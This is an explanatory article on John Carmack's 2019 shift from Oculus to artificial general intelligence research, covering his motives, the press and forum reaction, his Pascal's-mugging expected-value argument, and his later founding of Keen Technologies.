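# John Carmack's 2019 move from Oculus to artificial general intelligence

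## What did John Carmack announce in November 2019, and what led to it?

On 13 November 2019, John Carmack announced on Facebook that he was cutting back his work at the virtual-reality (VR) company Oculus to spend most of his time on artificial general intelligence. Carmack, an American programmer born in 1970, co-founded the games company id Software in 1991 and was lead programmer on *Wolfenstein 3D*, *Doom* and *Quake*, which helped make fast 3D graphics common on home computers. From 2000 to 2013 he also ran Armadillo Aerospace, a small Texas rocket company that he funded with his own money. In 2013 he joined Oculus, then a start-up, as chief technology officer (CTO), and he stayed after Facebook bought it for $2 billion in 2014.

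Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to learn and perform the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built or trained for one kind of task, such as playing chess or transcribing speech, and can outperform every human at that task while being useless at others. Carmack did not define AGI in 2019, but he explained the distinction in *John Carmack*, a five-hour episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from August 2022. He said narrow methods already gave superhuman results wherever someone could write down a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong an answer is so that training can reduce the score. He wanted a system that keeps learning throughout its life and has no particular task. He contrasted this with Gato, a model from the AI company DeepMind that played a set of Atari games and performed other tasks. Gato had learned the games from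 programs that could already play them, rather than from scratch, and people had hand-coded the reward for each game.

### The post

In November 2019, Carmack announced that he was becoming "Consulting CTO" of Oculus that week. He would keep a voice in development, but it would take only a "modest slice" of his time. UploadVR's *John Carmack Transitions To 'Consulting' Technical Role For Facebook's Oculus* gives the full text of the short announcement.

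Carmack, who was 49, wrote that in games, aerospace and VR he had always had at least a vague "line of sight" to the solution, even when the approach was unconventional or unproven. He had sometimes wondered how he would do on a problem where he could not see the solution at all, and he wanted to use the rest of his time to try one before he got too old.

In 2021, David Kushner published a fuller explanation from Carmack of "line of sight" in *Masters of Disruption*. When Carmack made his first side-scrolling games for the PC, arcade machines and consoles showed him what to aim for. For 3D games, he could look at the expensive image generators that Silicon Graphics and Evans & Sutherland sold. In each case, a working version existed and he had to get the same effect out of cheaper hardware, but the only working version of intelligence is biological.

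The choice of AGI got a sentence to itself in the post. Carmack thought AGI possible and enormously valuable, and he gave himself a "non-negligible chance" of making a difference, so that "by a Pascal's Mugging sort of logic" he ought to be working on it. (Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a minute chance of a vast reward seems to oblige you to accept an absurd offer.)

Carmack said he would work on artificial general intelligence, "for the time being at least", as a "Victorian Gentleman Scientist", working from home and recruiting his son to help. The phrase evokes a nineteenth-century amateur with a private income and a home laboratory. In 2022 Carmack explained it as a wealthy person going off to pursue science and do experiments. He ended the announcement by saying that his second choice of project had been cost-effective nuclear fission reactors, which would have been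 less suited to that way of working.

Carmack named no collaborators apart from his son, described no research plan and did not say when he expected results. He also did not complain about Facebook or VR.

### What changed at Facebook

Carmack gave up his job as CTO of Oculus, but a Facebook spokesperson insisted that he would remain at the company in his new role, Rob Price reported in *A top Facebook VR exec is taking a step away*. The spokesperson added that Facebook had no plans to hire another CTO for Oculus.

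He also kept a public role in the VR work. In September 2020, Facebook (2020) billed him as "Consulting CTO, Facebook Reality Labs", the name by then of its VR division, for one of his long unscripted talks at its annual conference, about Oculus products and the future of VR. Neither the post nor the spokesperson's remarks, as Price reported them, included the number of hours he would work. In the 2022 interview, Carmack described the role as one day a week but admitted that in practice he checked in every day, reading internal posts and testing things. That was nearly three years later, and the original terms may have been different. He held the role until December 2022.

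The AGI work was separate from this arrangement. Carmack planned to do it independently at home, and he did not join Facebook's large AI research group. He later said he had enough money to fund himself for the rest of his life.

### How he came to the decision

The fullest source on what led up to the post is Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, an early 2023 interview in which Carmack recalls events from more than three years before. He is candid, but he told Kushner in 2021 that he does not really trust his memory of anything he doesn't "continuously refresh and polish", and that the polishing itself slowly changes the memory. His account is therefore worth checking against dated records where any exist.

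As a teenager, Carmack had read some of the seminal books on AI, and he knew about symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write down facts and rules for a machine to reason with. He was then busy with other things, and he describes his knowledge of the field as a "technical bystander's understanding". When Lex Fridman first invited him onto his podcast, which Carmack estimated in 2022 was around 2018, he replied that he knew nothing about modern AI. He could offer only a perspective on machine perception, which he dealt with through the sensors in VR headsets.

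Carmack said in 2023 that he was drawn to AI by how much machine learning had achieved over the previous decade. AI had been through several cycles of hype, investment and collapse, and so had VR, which crashed so badly in the 1990s that people stopped wanting to talk about it. This time looked different to him, and he wanted to find out how much of it was real.

Carmack habitually goes away alone for a week with a computer and a stack of reference material, and he spent one of these retreats reimplementing the fundamentals of machine learning. In the Fridman interview, he said he wrote neural networks from scratch in the programming language C to be sure he understood backpropagation at the lowest level.

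A neural network is a set of layers of simple arithmetic units, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. To train one, you feed in an example and measure how far the output is from the right answer. Backpropagation then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process over many examples. Most people in the field let a software library do the calculus. Carmack told Kushner that he has no strong calculus background and that his games ran on algebra and trigonometry, so pride was probably not his only reason for writing out backpropagation by hand.

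By the end of the week, Carmack said, he understood enough to have a serious conversation with a researcher. In the 2023 interview he placed this retreat "about four years ago", which would mean late 2018 or early 2019 if taken literally. In both interviews he said it happened before OpenAI approached him, and 2018 seems the most likely year.

Sam Altman invited Carmack to YC 120, a conference held by Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. Altman was president of Y Combinator until 2019 and also a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI. Carmack normally avoids such events, but he went to this one and found, as he tells it, that Altman had arranged it "to jump me for a job pitch". Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other OpenAI co-founders, were there to help persuade him.

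In *YC 120*, Altman (2019) announced on 29 January that the conference would take place in Colorado on the weekend of 26 to 28 April. He wanted about 100 people who could use a better network and 20 who were already at the top of their fields, and he listed "Building AGI?" among the interests. If this is the gathering Carmack had in mind, OpenAI made its pitch in spring 2019, between six and seven months before the post. That is a shorter gap than his phrase "about four years ago" might suggest.

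Carmack is the only source for what happened with OpenAI, but he has told the story twice and the two versions agree on the main point. He was not a machine-learning expert, and he thought OpenAI wanted him mostly for systems optimisation, which means making software run as fast as the hardware allows. He didn't take the job. But the interest of people he regarded as leaders in the field "planted the seed", he said in 2023. In 2022 he had put it more strongly, calling Altman's approach the point where "this all really started for me". The 2022 description doesn't quite fit with the retreat, which both accounts place earlier. Perhaps the retreat satisfied his curiosity and the job offer made him think of AGI as something he might do himself.

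He then asked Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, for a reading list and received a list of about 40 research papers. As Carmack told it in 2023, Sutskever promised that anyone who really learned them would know 90% of what mattered in the field. Carmack had put the figure at 80% in 2022, a small discrepancy that suggests the quotation is a reconstruction. He says he read all the papers several times.

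Since the 2023 interview, people have tried to work out what was on the list. The best-known candidate, which a LessWrong post reproduces under the title *List of 27 papers (supposedly) given to John Carmack by Ilya Sutskever*, is too short and has no firm provenance. The list's date matters more here than its contents, because Carmack told the story as if he read the papers before making the decision. The list seems to date from about the beginning of 2020, because in a tweet reproduced by Turing Post, apparently from February 2023, Carmack wondered what Sutskever would add "from the last three years". One LessWrong reader's guess of 2021 or 2022 therefore looks too late.

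In the same month, alan-stark asked on Hacker News, *What were the papers on the list Ilya Sutskever gave John Carmack?*, and another user replied with an unattributed quotation that is almost certainly from Carmack. According to the quotation, Meta (Facebook's name since 2021) automatically deletes email after two years, and the message with the papers was gone when he looked for it "last year". If he looked in 2022, Sutskever sent the papers in 2020 at the latest. Carmack could equally have received the list in mid-2019 and finished it before November, or worked through it in his first months at home, so I would not cite the forty papers as a cause of his decision.

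His interest, at least, was public before the post. He had already talked about AGI on Joe Rogan's podcast that August.

### Discontent with virtual reality

Carmack also said in the 2023 account that he was having "real issues" at the company over large-scale strategy and thought large fractions of its money were "really poorly spent". His five-year contract, which dated from the sale of Oculus, was coming to an end, and he decided then to get more serious about AGI.

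Carmack's remarks at the time show some of the discontent. Road to VR noted that he had worked mainly on Oculus's mobile products. The first of these was Gear VR, a headset made with Samsung that went on sale in 2014 and used the owner's phone as its screen and computer. Oculus VR's *Save the Date* (2019) listed that year's Oculus Connect conference for 25 and 26 September. In his keynote on the second day, Carmack gave what he called a "eulogy" for Gear VR. He said its days were numbered, and GamesIndustry.biz's *Oculus' John Carmack calls Gear VR "a missed opportunity"* quoted him as saying "we missed an opportunity here".

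Road to VR's *Oculus CTO Explains Why "Gear VR's days are numbered"* reports that people who tried Gear VR stopped using it at a far higher rate than with any other Oculus headset. Carmack blamed the setup, which required taking out your phone, removing its case and docking it in a fiddly mount. Cutting the price barely helped keep users. He called the product a "leaky bucket", the kind that growing companies learn not to pour effort into, and said Oculus had spent a lot of money on it anyway. He had looked at a spreadsheet of content spending and said some of the apps on it "did almost nothing".

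Carmack was complaining about wasted money seven weeks before the November 2019 post. But he was talking about one product, which was already on its way out, and he included himself among the people who had got it wrong. The broader disagreement over strategy appears only in the later interview. By then he had just resigned altogether, and Meta's spending on VR was in the headlines, as he remarked himself. His frustration in 2022 may have affected how he remembered 2019.

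His other public complaint that autumn was milder. The VR Awards gave him a lifetime achievement award, which he accepted by video, and Geeky Gadgets (2019) had posted the speech by 12 November, the day before his announcement. In the transcript in UploadVR's *Carmack Awarded VR Lifetime Achievement, Isn't 'Satisfied' With Tech's Pace*, he calls the honour possibly premature and says he is "often kind of grumpy around the office" because progress has been too slow. He says that whenever he puts on a headset, his mind covers everything in to-do notes. He gives no hint that he is about to hand most of that work to other people, and taken alone, the speech suggests he is impatient but means to stay.

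The contract is the part of Carmack's account that best explains the timing. Only he has described its terms, but a five-year contract starting when Facebook bought Oculus in 2014 would have ended in 2019. Nate Mitchell, the last Oculus founder still at the company, had also left that August.

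## How did the press and the AI community react?

Reporters had only a Facebook post of about 200 words and a few sentences from the company to work from. Most wrote for readers of games and technology news, and they treated the announcement as a story about Oculus, whose chief technology officer was cutting his hours to work on AI.

### How far had he gone?

Carmack had a new title and a much smaller job, but he still worked for Facebook. Some outlets got this wrong. Kotaku Australia (2019) opened with the news that he was "leaving the company". SiliconANGLE's *John Carmack steps down as CTO of Oculus to tackle artificial general intelligence* (2019) said in one sentence that he was without "a formal role in the company" and that he was becoming consulting CTO. The article also quoted Facebook's statement to Variety, which listed his duties as advising on strategy, building proofs of concept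 to find out what was technically feasible, and speaking up for users. SiliconANGLE also misidentified Oculus founder Palmer Luckey as its former chief executive, a job Brendan Iribe had held.

Rob Price's article for Business Insider, which Business Insider India (2019) also ran, had a headline about Carmack taking "a step away from the company". The article itself was better. It introduced his announcement as a "goodbye post" but also reported the spokesperson's insistence that he was staying. Road to VR's phrase, "much-less-than-full-time CTO", was probably the most accurate description published that week.

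VRScout made a stranger mistake by attributing the "line of sight" passage from Carmack's Facebook post to the video speech in which he accepted his VR lifetime achievement award. Anyone who relied on VRScout would wrongly think he had hinted at his next career in that speech.

Oculus told Carmack on Twitter the same day that it was "glad you're still on board to make VR magic happen", whether as a CTO or a Victorian gentleman scientist. It also looked forward to their next impromptu contest at *Beat Saber*, a VR rhythm game. Kotaku Australia printed the tweet a few lines after stating that he was leaving.

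### What the reports told readers about AGI

Two short pieces put the AI ahead of the headsets: Thurrott's *John Carmack Steps Down at Oculus, Will Tackle AI* (2019) and Medley's *John Carmack steps down as CTO of Oculus to develop Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), on the laptop-review site Notebookcheck. Brightman's *Oculus' John Carmack stepping down to focus on artificial general intelligence* (2019), on the games-business site GameDaily, covered both subjects at the greatest length. The table also lists four reports that focused on Carmack's job, including Engadget's *John Carmack takes a step back at Oculus to work on human-like AI* (2019) and GamesIndustry.biz's *John Carmack moves to "consulting CTO" role at Oculus*.

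| Report | Led with | Description of the move | Explanation of AGI | Danger from AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engadget | VR | "takes a step back" | AI that picks up intellectual tasks as a human does, unlike algorithms built for one task | Only in a joke by Carmack |
| SiliconANGLE | VR | "steps down" | AI that could understand or learn anything a human can; does not exist and, some argue, never will | Not mentioned |
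| Business Insider India | VR | "stepping away" | A branch of AI research aiming at flexible, human-like intelligence | Not mentioned |
| GamesIndustry.biz | VR | "effectively stepped down" | None | Not mentioned |
| Brightman | VR | "stepping down" | AI that passes the Turing test and can learn and understand anything a human can | An older quotation from OpenAI |
| Medley | AI | "steps down" | "AI on steroids", which learns by something like human thought instead of "code-based algorithms" | Not mentioned |
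| Thurrott | AI | "steps down" | "Full AI", as opposed to the narrow AI in digital assistants | Not mentioned |

Engadget and Thurrott explained the distinction readers most needed, between general and narrow AI, and Endicott's *John Carmack steps back from Oculus to focus on AI* repeated Engadget's version for Windows Central readers. Medley's contrast is wrong, because an AGI would still run on code and narrow systems already learned from examples in 2019. Brightman's mention of the Turing test is also slightly confusing. In that test, a judge exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. A program could converse well enough to pass and still be unable to do most of what people do.

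PC Gamer's *John Carmack is stepping back from Oculus to work on artificial intelligence* reproduced a long Wikipedia passage on Pascal's mugging but did not explain AGI. UploadVR, unusually, looked up Carmack's earlier comments on the subject and quoted what he had said on Joe Rogan's podcast about when AGI might arrive.

Brightman was the only one of these writers to discuss the dangers seriously. He drew on an interview Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's CTO, had given GameDaily the year before. Brockman's main worry was that AGI could bring very rapid change, and he described three ways this could go badly: a malicious person could use it, a system could behave in ways its designers had not intended, or a very small number of people could own an economy that grew without improving anyone else's life. Brightman connected this to Carmack's plans only at the end, where he hoped Carmack would help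 "keep the machines on our side".

VRScout joked about the danger, wishing Carmack luck in "creating the AI apocalypse". Carmack joined in on 14 November with a tweet that Engadget added to its report. The businessman Elon Musk had compared AGI to "summoning the demon", and Carmack thought it would be "poetic" if he could make progress on it, presumably because he was famous for *Doom*, a game about shooting demons.

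These reports focused on what Oculus was losing and said almost nothing about what AI research might gain. None quoted an AI researcher on whether Carmack had a chance of succeeding. Brockman's comments were about AGI in general and came a year before Carmack's move. A search found no public responses from named researchers that November, although it could easily have missed a passing remark on Twitter.

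### Had Carmack soured on virtual reality?

By November 2019 all the founders of Oculus had left. Jack McCauley left first, followed by Luckey in March 2017. According to SiliconANGLE, Facebook had pushed Luckey out, possibly because of his politics. Iribe left in October 2018, Michael Antonov earlier in 2019 and Nate Mitchell that August. Max Cohen, who had led the work on mobile VR, left a week after Mitchell announced his departure. Price and Engadget noted that the founders of WhatsApp and Instagram, which Facebook had also bought, had left too. In Price's account, they left as Facebook tied their products more closely to its own.

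Carmack was not a founder of Oculus, but it was natural to group his move with the founders' departures. Brightman thought stock options might explain when Iribe and Mitchell left, since neither would have wanted to give up millions of dollars. He found Carmack's case "less clear" and guessed that he was both interested in AI and dissatisfied with Oculus. Carmack later gave both reasons himself.

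The Verge put the idea more strongly, suggesting that Carmack "may have soured on VR", in the excerpt that opens Slashdot's *John Carmack Stepping Down As CTO of Oculus To Work On AI* (2019). It cited his "eulogy" for Gear VR, which it dated to October although he had given it in September, and his complaint in the award speech about the pace of progress. Neither is strong evidence, because the eulogy concerned only Gear VR, and people who have lost interest in a technology do not usually complain that it is improving too slowly.

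Carter Rogers, an analyst at the research firm SuperData, had a more specific theory. He told Brightman that Oculus was concentrating on headsets with mass-market potential, such as the self-contained Quest, and less on the most advanced technology. Rogers thought this was probably good business but not what the "old guard" had signed up for. His theory doesn't explain Carmack's move very well, because Carmack had spent most of his time at Oculus on cheap mobile hardware. One Slashdot reader pointed out that Carmack's annual conference talks were almost entirely about mobile VR, and that he seemed to have more fun getting surprising results out of weak machines than working with the best ones.

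Rogers had better grounds for calling Carmack and Facebook "a somewhat awkward fit". Carmack apparently had no Facebook account before the acquisition, and had indicated that he was less interested in social VR than others at the company were. The disagreement was still visible in October 2021. On the day Facebook renamed itself Meta, Mark Zuckerberg used its annual conference to promote the "metaverse", a virtual world in which people would meet as avatars. Carmack spoke at the same event and was "much less bullish", Meyer (2021) reported in Fortune. He had evidently not given up on VR, since he was still publicly debating how to do it.

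Some of the VR press worried more about how Carmack's move would affect others in VR than about his motives. GamesBeat's *John Carmack moves to 'consulting CTO' role at Oculus* called his departure, "if it really is that", a blow to VR, which had struggled to find a mainstream audience, because he had done so much to persuade developers that it was worth their time.

### Could a games programmer help?

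Readers of technical forums were more interested in whether Carmack would be any good at AI. Some of their arguments are sound, but the threads contain a few dozen comments, mostly under pseudonyms and often from people with no evident background in AI research, so they do not represent the opinion of the field.

The story on Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, drew 41 comments, many of them about motion sickness, headset prices and dislike of Facebook. The discussion of AI began when one reader said that the field could use fresh insights and that Carmack's capacity for hard work would help. Slashdot's summary mistakenly called Oculus an "augmented-reality company"; Oculus made virtual-reality headsets, which replace the user's view of the real world instead of adding images to it.

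Another reader disagreed, arguing that Carmack's tricks had been elegant and necessary when games had to make full use of every clock cycle, but had made programs only a few times faster. An AI researcher could double a program's speed by waiting a year or two for better hardware. In a follow-up, apparently the same reader admitted that this point was weak, because hardware had improved at a similar rate in the 1990s, and offered a stronger one. Researchers could already spread the training of a neural network across many machines, so if computing power were the obstacle to general AI, DeepMind, Google or even one of the larger universities could simply use more of it. The reader concluded that the obstacle had to be theoretical and that general AI would need "a fundamental breakthrough or a hundred".

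A third reader suggested that the missing theory might be Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together. The reader argued that brains learn this way, whereas existing systems needed far too many examples. On this view, the field needed a new method of learning, and making the current one run faster would not solve the problem.

Carmack's defenders replied that speed had never been his main talent. One said that he found useful information that everyone else had missed in datasheets and scraps of documentation, and that his discoveries look obvious only in retrospect. Dan East, who had spent hundreds of hours in the source code of *Quake* while adapting the game for handheld computers, said that Carmack took ideas other people had invented, sometimes decades earlier, and found a way to make them run on machines that were only just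 capable of it.

East's example was the binary space partitioning tree, a data structure that repeatedly divides a game level in two so that the program can quickly work out what to draw. For *Quake*, Carmack's team built these trees in advance, along with a record of which parts of a level were visible from which others, so the player's computer had much less to do. East also admired Carmack for being willing to throw away whole sections of working code, even close to a deadline, when he found a better approach. But East considered him "an implementer and not necessarily a leader", and did not know whether the same strengths would bring success in another field.

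Carmack, as East described him, would be most useful if the main ideas behind AGI already existed and nobody had yet made them work. The sceptic assumed that they did not exist, and Carmack's statement that he could not see a solution gives that view some support. The argument about computing power has proved weak, however, because the large laboratories had not come close to exhausting what more of it could do. In the following years they made much of their progress by training similar networks on a vastly larger scale, which took a great deal of systems engineering. Carmack thought OpenAI had wanted him for this kind of work, so at least one leading laboratory seems to have valued his skills more than the sceptic did.

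One Slashdot reader raised a different objection, that Carmack would find AI even more frustrating than VR. The reader wrote that if Carmack was unhappy with the pace of progress in headsets, he should wait until he saw how slow AI research had been, and warned that "winter is coming", a reference to AI winters, when funding and interest collapse. The forecast was reasonable given the field's history, but no such winter followed.

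The reception was warmer on the forum of fast.ai, an organisation that teaches a free course in deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. One member was delighted that Jeremy Howard, who teaches the course, would have someone on his level to talk to, and hoped that Carmack would bring "all the game engine geniuses with him". That would be a reason for optimism even if Carmack made no breakthrough himself, since his example might draw other good programmers into the field. The same member hoped Carmack would save time by taking the course, though he had already taught himself the basics the slow way, in C.

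On LessWrong, a forum whose members had discussed the risks of advanced AI for years, the thread *[Link] John Carmack working on AGI* was short and friendly. One reader asked whether Carmack would join DeepMind or OpenAI or work independently. After someone pasted in the announcement, a reader suggested sending him the "sequences" (series of linked essays) from the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The reader called them "interesting subproblems to think about" and did not suggest that he stop or slow down. The only real complaint in the thread was about his use of the term "Pascal's mugging".

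## Why did he choose AGI, and did working alone at home last?

Carmack's argument for AGI takes up one sentence of the November 2019 post, which Willison (2019) copied onto his programming blog the next day. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI is possible.
2. It would be enormously valuable.
3. Carmack has a non-negligible chance of making a difference.
4. So he should be working on it.

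Carmack's conclusion depends on an unstated rule that he should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Under that rule, a project that will probably fail can still be the best choice if success would be worth enough. The conclusion also depends on his having no better use for his time. Carmack called this reasoning "a Pascal's Mugging sort of logic".

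### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, invented the term. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), he imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he isn't paid. The arrows are a notation for numbers too big to write with ordinary exponents. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is vastly bigger.

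The stranger is almost certainly lying, but Yudkowsky was considering an AI that judges a claim's likelihood by the length of the shortest program that could describe it. An extra arrow lengthens the program only slightly, so the claim becomes only slightly less likely, while the number of lives at stake grows enormously. The AI would therefore pay, and remote possibilities would come to dominate everything it did. Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay. He said he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality, and admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

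Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise and added numbers. The philosopher Blaise Pascal meets a mugger who has forgotten his gun and offers to take Pascal's wallet and repay many times its contents the next day. Pascal at first reasonably replies that the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to have the money. The mugger then claims magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion.

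Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days in return. Dividing 10^18 by 10^16 gives an expected 100 days, or 99 after subtracting the day Pascal gives up. He finds no flaw in the math and hands over his wallet.

The trick works because the mugger can always name a prize big enough to make up for whatever low probability Pascal gives him. It seems absurd because nobody would normally act on such a small probability. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* makes the same point, and notes that people sometimes misapply the term to any high-stakes case. Even *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later dialogue that replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future, relies on an "infinitesimally low likelihood".

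Carmack's chance was far larger than the one in Bostrom's story. He called it "non-negligible" in the same sentence, and the figure of about 2% he gave in 2023 is 200 trillion times as large.

A reader in the LessWrong thread *[Link] John Carmack working on AGI* was a little sad to see him use the term, because it describes something you should never do. The reader saw an ordinary case for working on AI: it will very likely be a big deal, and good researchers have a large effect on how a field develops. The reader thought the problem was hard, but not as hard as guessing a random hundred-character password. Another reader replied that Carmack was probably looking for a general word for a Pascal-like situation, and that "Pascal's wager" wouldn't have worked because the original wager wasn't a valid argument. That seems the most likely explanation, since Carmack meant a long shot with a huge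 prize and English has no neat technical term for one.

### What was the bet worth?

Carmack gave no numbers in 2019. He told Dallas Innovates in early 2023, in its *Exclusive Q&A*, that "a couple percent chance of doing this" was a reasonable bet for him when success would be worth trillions. A 2% chance of $1 trillion, a low figure, has an expected value of $20 billion.

Carmack's alternative was a company that would use AI to make content for games, which Brendan Iribe, the former chief executive of Oculus, wanted him to join. Carmack considered it an almost guaranteed "unicorn", a start-up worth at least $1 billion. On these figures, the expected value of pursuing AGI was twenty times higher, but it would be lower if his chance of success were below 0.1%. This is another difference from the mugging, where the mugger responds to a lower probability by promising more. Carmack's conclusion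 depends on his estimate of his own odds, and nobody has a track record of inventing AGI to check it against.

The "couple percent" also measures something slightly different from the chance he gave himself in 2019, when he hoped to make a difference. He could do that by supplying one useful idea, whereas "doing this" sounds more like reaching AGI itself, which would be less likely but more valuable. In the same 2023 interview, he said he was telling investors only that he had a non-negligible chance of working out some of the important things.

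A bigger difficulty is that Carmack considered AGI "essentially inevitable". If someone else would build it anyway, he can take credit only for the time he saves, not for its whole value. He partly acknowledged this when he said that his talent was for bringing inevitable things forward, and that 3D games would have arrived years later without him.

The calculation also leaves out harm. Carmack did not expect a sudden catastrophe, but a calculation about a technology this powerful should still include some chance of a bad result. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how much these two points matter. It assumes a discount rate of 5% a year, so a benefit is worth 5% more than the same benefit a year later.

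| If Carmack succeeds | Value of his success | Expected value at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| The world gets AGI it would never have had | $1 trillion | $20 billion |
| AGI arrives five years sooner | about $217 billion | about $4.3 billion |
| AGI arrives one year sooner | about $48 billion | about $1 billion |
| The world gets AGI it would never have had, with a 10% chance that it does $10 trillion of damage | nothing, on balance | nothing |

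If his work brings AGI only a year sooner, the bet is worth about as much as Iribe's company. A believer in AGI could argue that $1 trillion is far too low, and Carmack did say "trillions", but a higher estimate of what AGI can do probably requires a higher estimate of the damage too. Whether AGI is inevitable also matters less to an investor than to the world, because the first company to build it might own much of the value even if a rival was a year behind.

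Carmack acknowledged that none of this would make the bet sensible for most people. With a 2% chance of success, it would probably fail, and someone with one career and a mortgage can't rely on the average outcome over many lives. He said he could take the risk because he was "not worried about ruin". In the 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he estimated that he could spend a million dollars a year for the rest of his life without noticing.

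Carmack told Fridman that he might have "a couple more swings at bat" before his abilities declined with age, so the main thing he gave up to work on AGI was one of the few other big projects he could still attempt.

### Why not nuclear power?

Carmack's main alternative to AGI was economical nuclear fission. He thought the nuclear industry resembled aerospace before SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, because the physics allowed something far cheaper but sluggish organisations stood in the way. He told Kushner in 2021 that rockets could clearly have been 10 or 100 times cheaper than they were, and that nuclear energy seemed much the same, though he gave no figure for it.

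In 2022 he reasoned that a nuclear plant could waste fuel and still save money, because uranium fuel accounts for only a couple of percent of the cost of nuclear electricity. Using fuel five times less efficiently would add only about 8% to the cost, and the plant could still be much cheaper overall if the rest of it cost much less to build. He was more critical of fusion, which needs immensely complicated machinery "just to make something hot", whereas refined uranium gets hot when you put enough of it together. He planned to build a reactor, power his own building with it and wait for the government to accept it.

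Carmack thought somebody should work on cheap fission reactors, but it would take politics, a decent-sized team and a lot of coordination between departments, which he does not enjoy. He never gave odds or a value for fission, so he did not choose by comparing two expected values. He could also see roughly what a cheap reactor would involve, and he said in the 2019 post that he wanted to try something where he couldn't see the solution.

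### Could one person make a difference?

The third premise is the hardest to believe, and Carmack's 2019 post offered no support for it. He gave his reasons in 2022, when he said this might be the "highest leverage moment" for a single individual in the history of the world, because the code for AGI would probably be tens of thousands of lines long. A web browser such as Chrome has 20 to 30 million lines, more than anyone could type in a lifetime.

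The first of his two arguments for such a low number came from biology. A person's DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and he estimated that about 40 megabytes of it shapes the brain. At 40 characters a line, that is a million lines of code, which is still more than his number, so the argument also depends on his assumption that DNA stores its instructions wastefully.

The other argument was that the core code of the AI systems of the time, such as the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold, was only thousands of lines long, not counting the large software libraries it used. This is better evidence, since those programs exist and people can count the lines. But a short program can still be very hard to find, and the one in our DNA took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

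Carmack thought AGI was only a few insights away. In 2022 he bet that fewer than six were missing, each simple enough to write on the back of an envelope, and in 2023 he still said about half a dozen. He could not say what they were, so the number is a hunch. He also suspected that early versions of them were already in the research literature, perhaps in work from the 1970s to the 1990s that researchers had abandoned because their computers were too slow. Reviving such work would suit Carmack, whom Dan East had praised on Slashdot for his ability to take other people's old ideas and make them run.

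Carmack thought the thousands of researchers at the large laboratories might not find the missing ideas first, even if those ideas were simple, because they thought too much alike. The companies hired from the same pool of academics and everyone read the same work, so when OpenAI released an image generator, Google and Facebook followed within months.

Carmack borrowed an analogy from machine learning. Training a neural network is like walking downhill in fog by always taking the steepest step, which can leave you in a shallow valley when there is a much deeper one over the next ridge. One remedy is to start several walkers in random places. Carmack proposed to be one of those walkers, starting from a background in systems engineering that few academics shared.

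This is a reasonable case for having some people work outside the laboratories, but it doesn't show that an outsider is likely to win, and Carmack didn't think it did. He told Kushner that the conventional approach would "almost certainly" work given enough time and resources, and that he would add very little value as "the 1020th smart guy" to pursue it. He was looking for a shortcut, a "clever hack" that might need 1% of the resources. Such a shortcut would save less time if the laboratories progressed faster by spending more on computing.

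Hardware also limited what he could do alone. Carmack guessed that running a human-level AGI would take thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI. One person might be able to write the program, but he would need a company's worth of hardware to test it.

### From gentleman scientist to company founder

Carmack worked as a self-funded amateur for two years and nine months. By August 2022 he had decided the arrangement wasn't working well enough.

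His job at Meta was part of the trouble, because it still took some of his attention every day. His wealth was the other problem, because it left him free to "meander", following whatever seemed interesting instead of concentrating on the main question. He noticed that he rarely rented GPUs from Google, although the cost was trivial to him, because he could always find something else to do. So he bought a DGX Station, an Nvidia computer for AI research, for about $250,000, and put it where it would "mock" him whenever its fans were silent. He said he ran many more experiments after that, mostly four copies of the same one with different settings.

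Outside investment served the same purpose on a larger scale. In August 2022, Carmack announced that his company, Keen Technologies, had raised $20 million. Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's New Holy Grail* reports that he stressed he could have funded the company himself, but thought other people's money would make him more disciplined. He told Fridman that he had "an overactive sense of responsibility" about it, and called the investment a "forcing function".

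He was also thinking of Armadillo Aerospace, the rocket company he had run alongside his software work. He thought he had not been "all-in" enough for it to succeed, and he credited Musk with teaching him that lesson.

The investors included Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub; Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe; and the investment firms Sequoia Capital and Capital Factory. Bryan Chambers of Capital Factory said his firm had followed Carmack since the 2019 announcement. Carmack told all the investors that they were making a long-term bet with a low probability of success. He planned to make the money last and to find the missing insights before he spent $100 million on a warehouse full of GPUs.

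In December 2022, Carmack left Meta to work on Keen full time. He was no longer working alone, having hired Gloria Kennickell, an engineer from the Dallas area, and his brother Peter, who handled the finances from Kansas City. He still worked in an upstairs office at home, at least into early 2023.

### Richard Sutton and the Atari robot

Richard Sutton, Keen's best-known recruit, joined in 2023. He is a principal founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and he later shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Amii, the Canadian AI institute where Sutton is chief scientific adviser, announced the partnership and said the two men aimed to have a "genuine AI prototype" by 2030. Sutton kept his posts at Amii and the University of Alberta. Carmack said they both stood "somewhat outside the mainstream", in a field where passing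 fashions might be holding back important breakthroughs.

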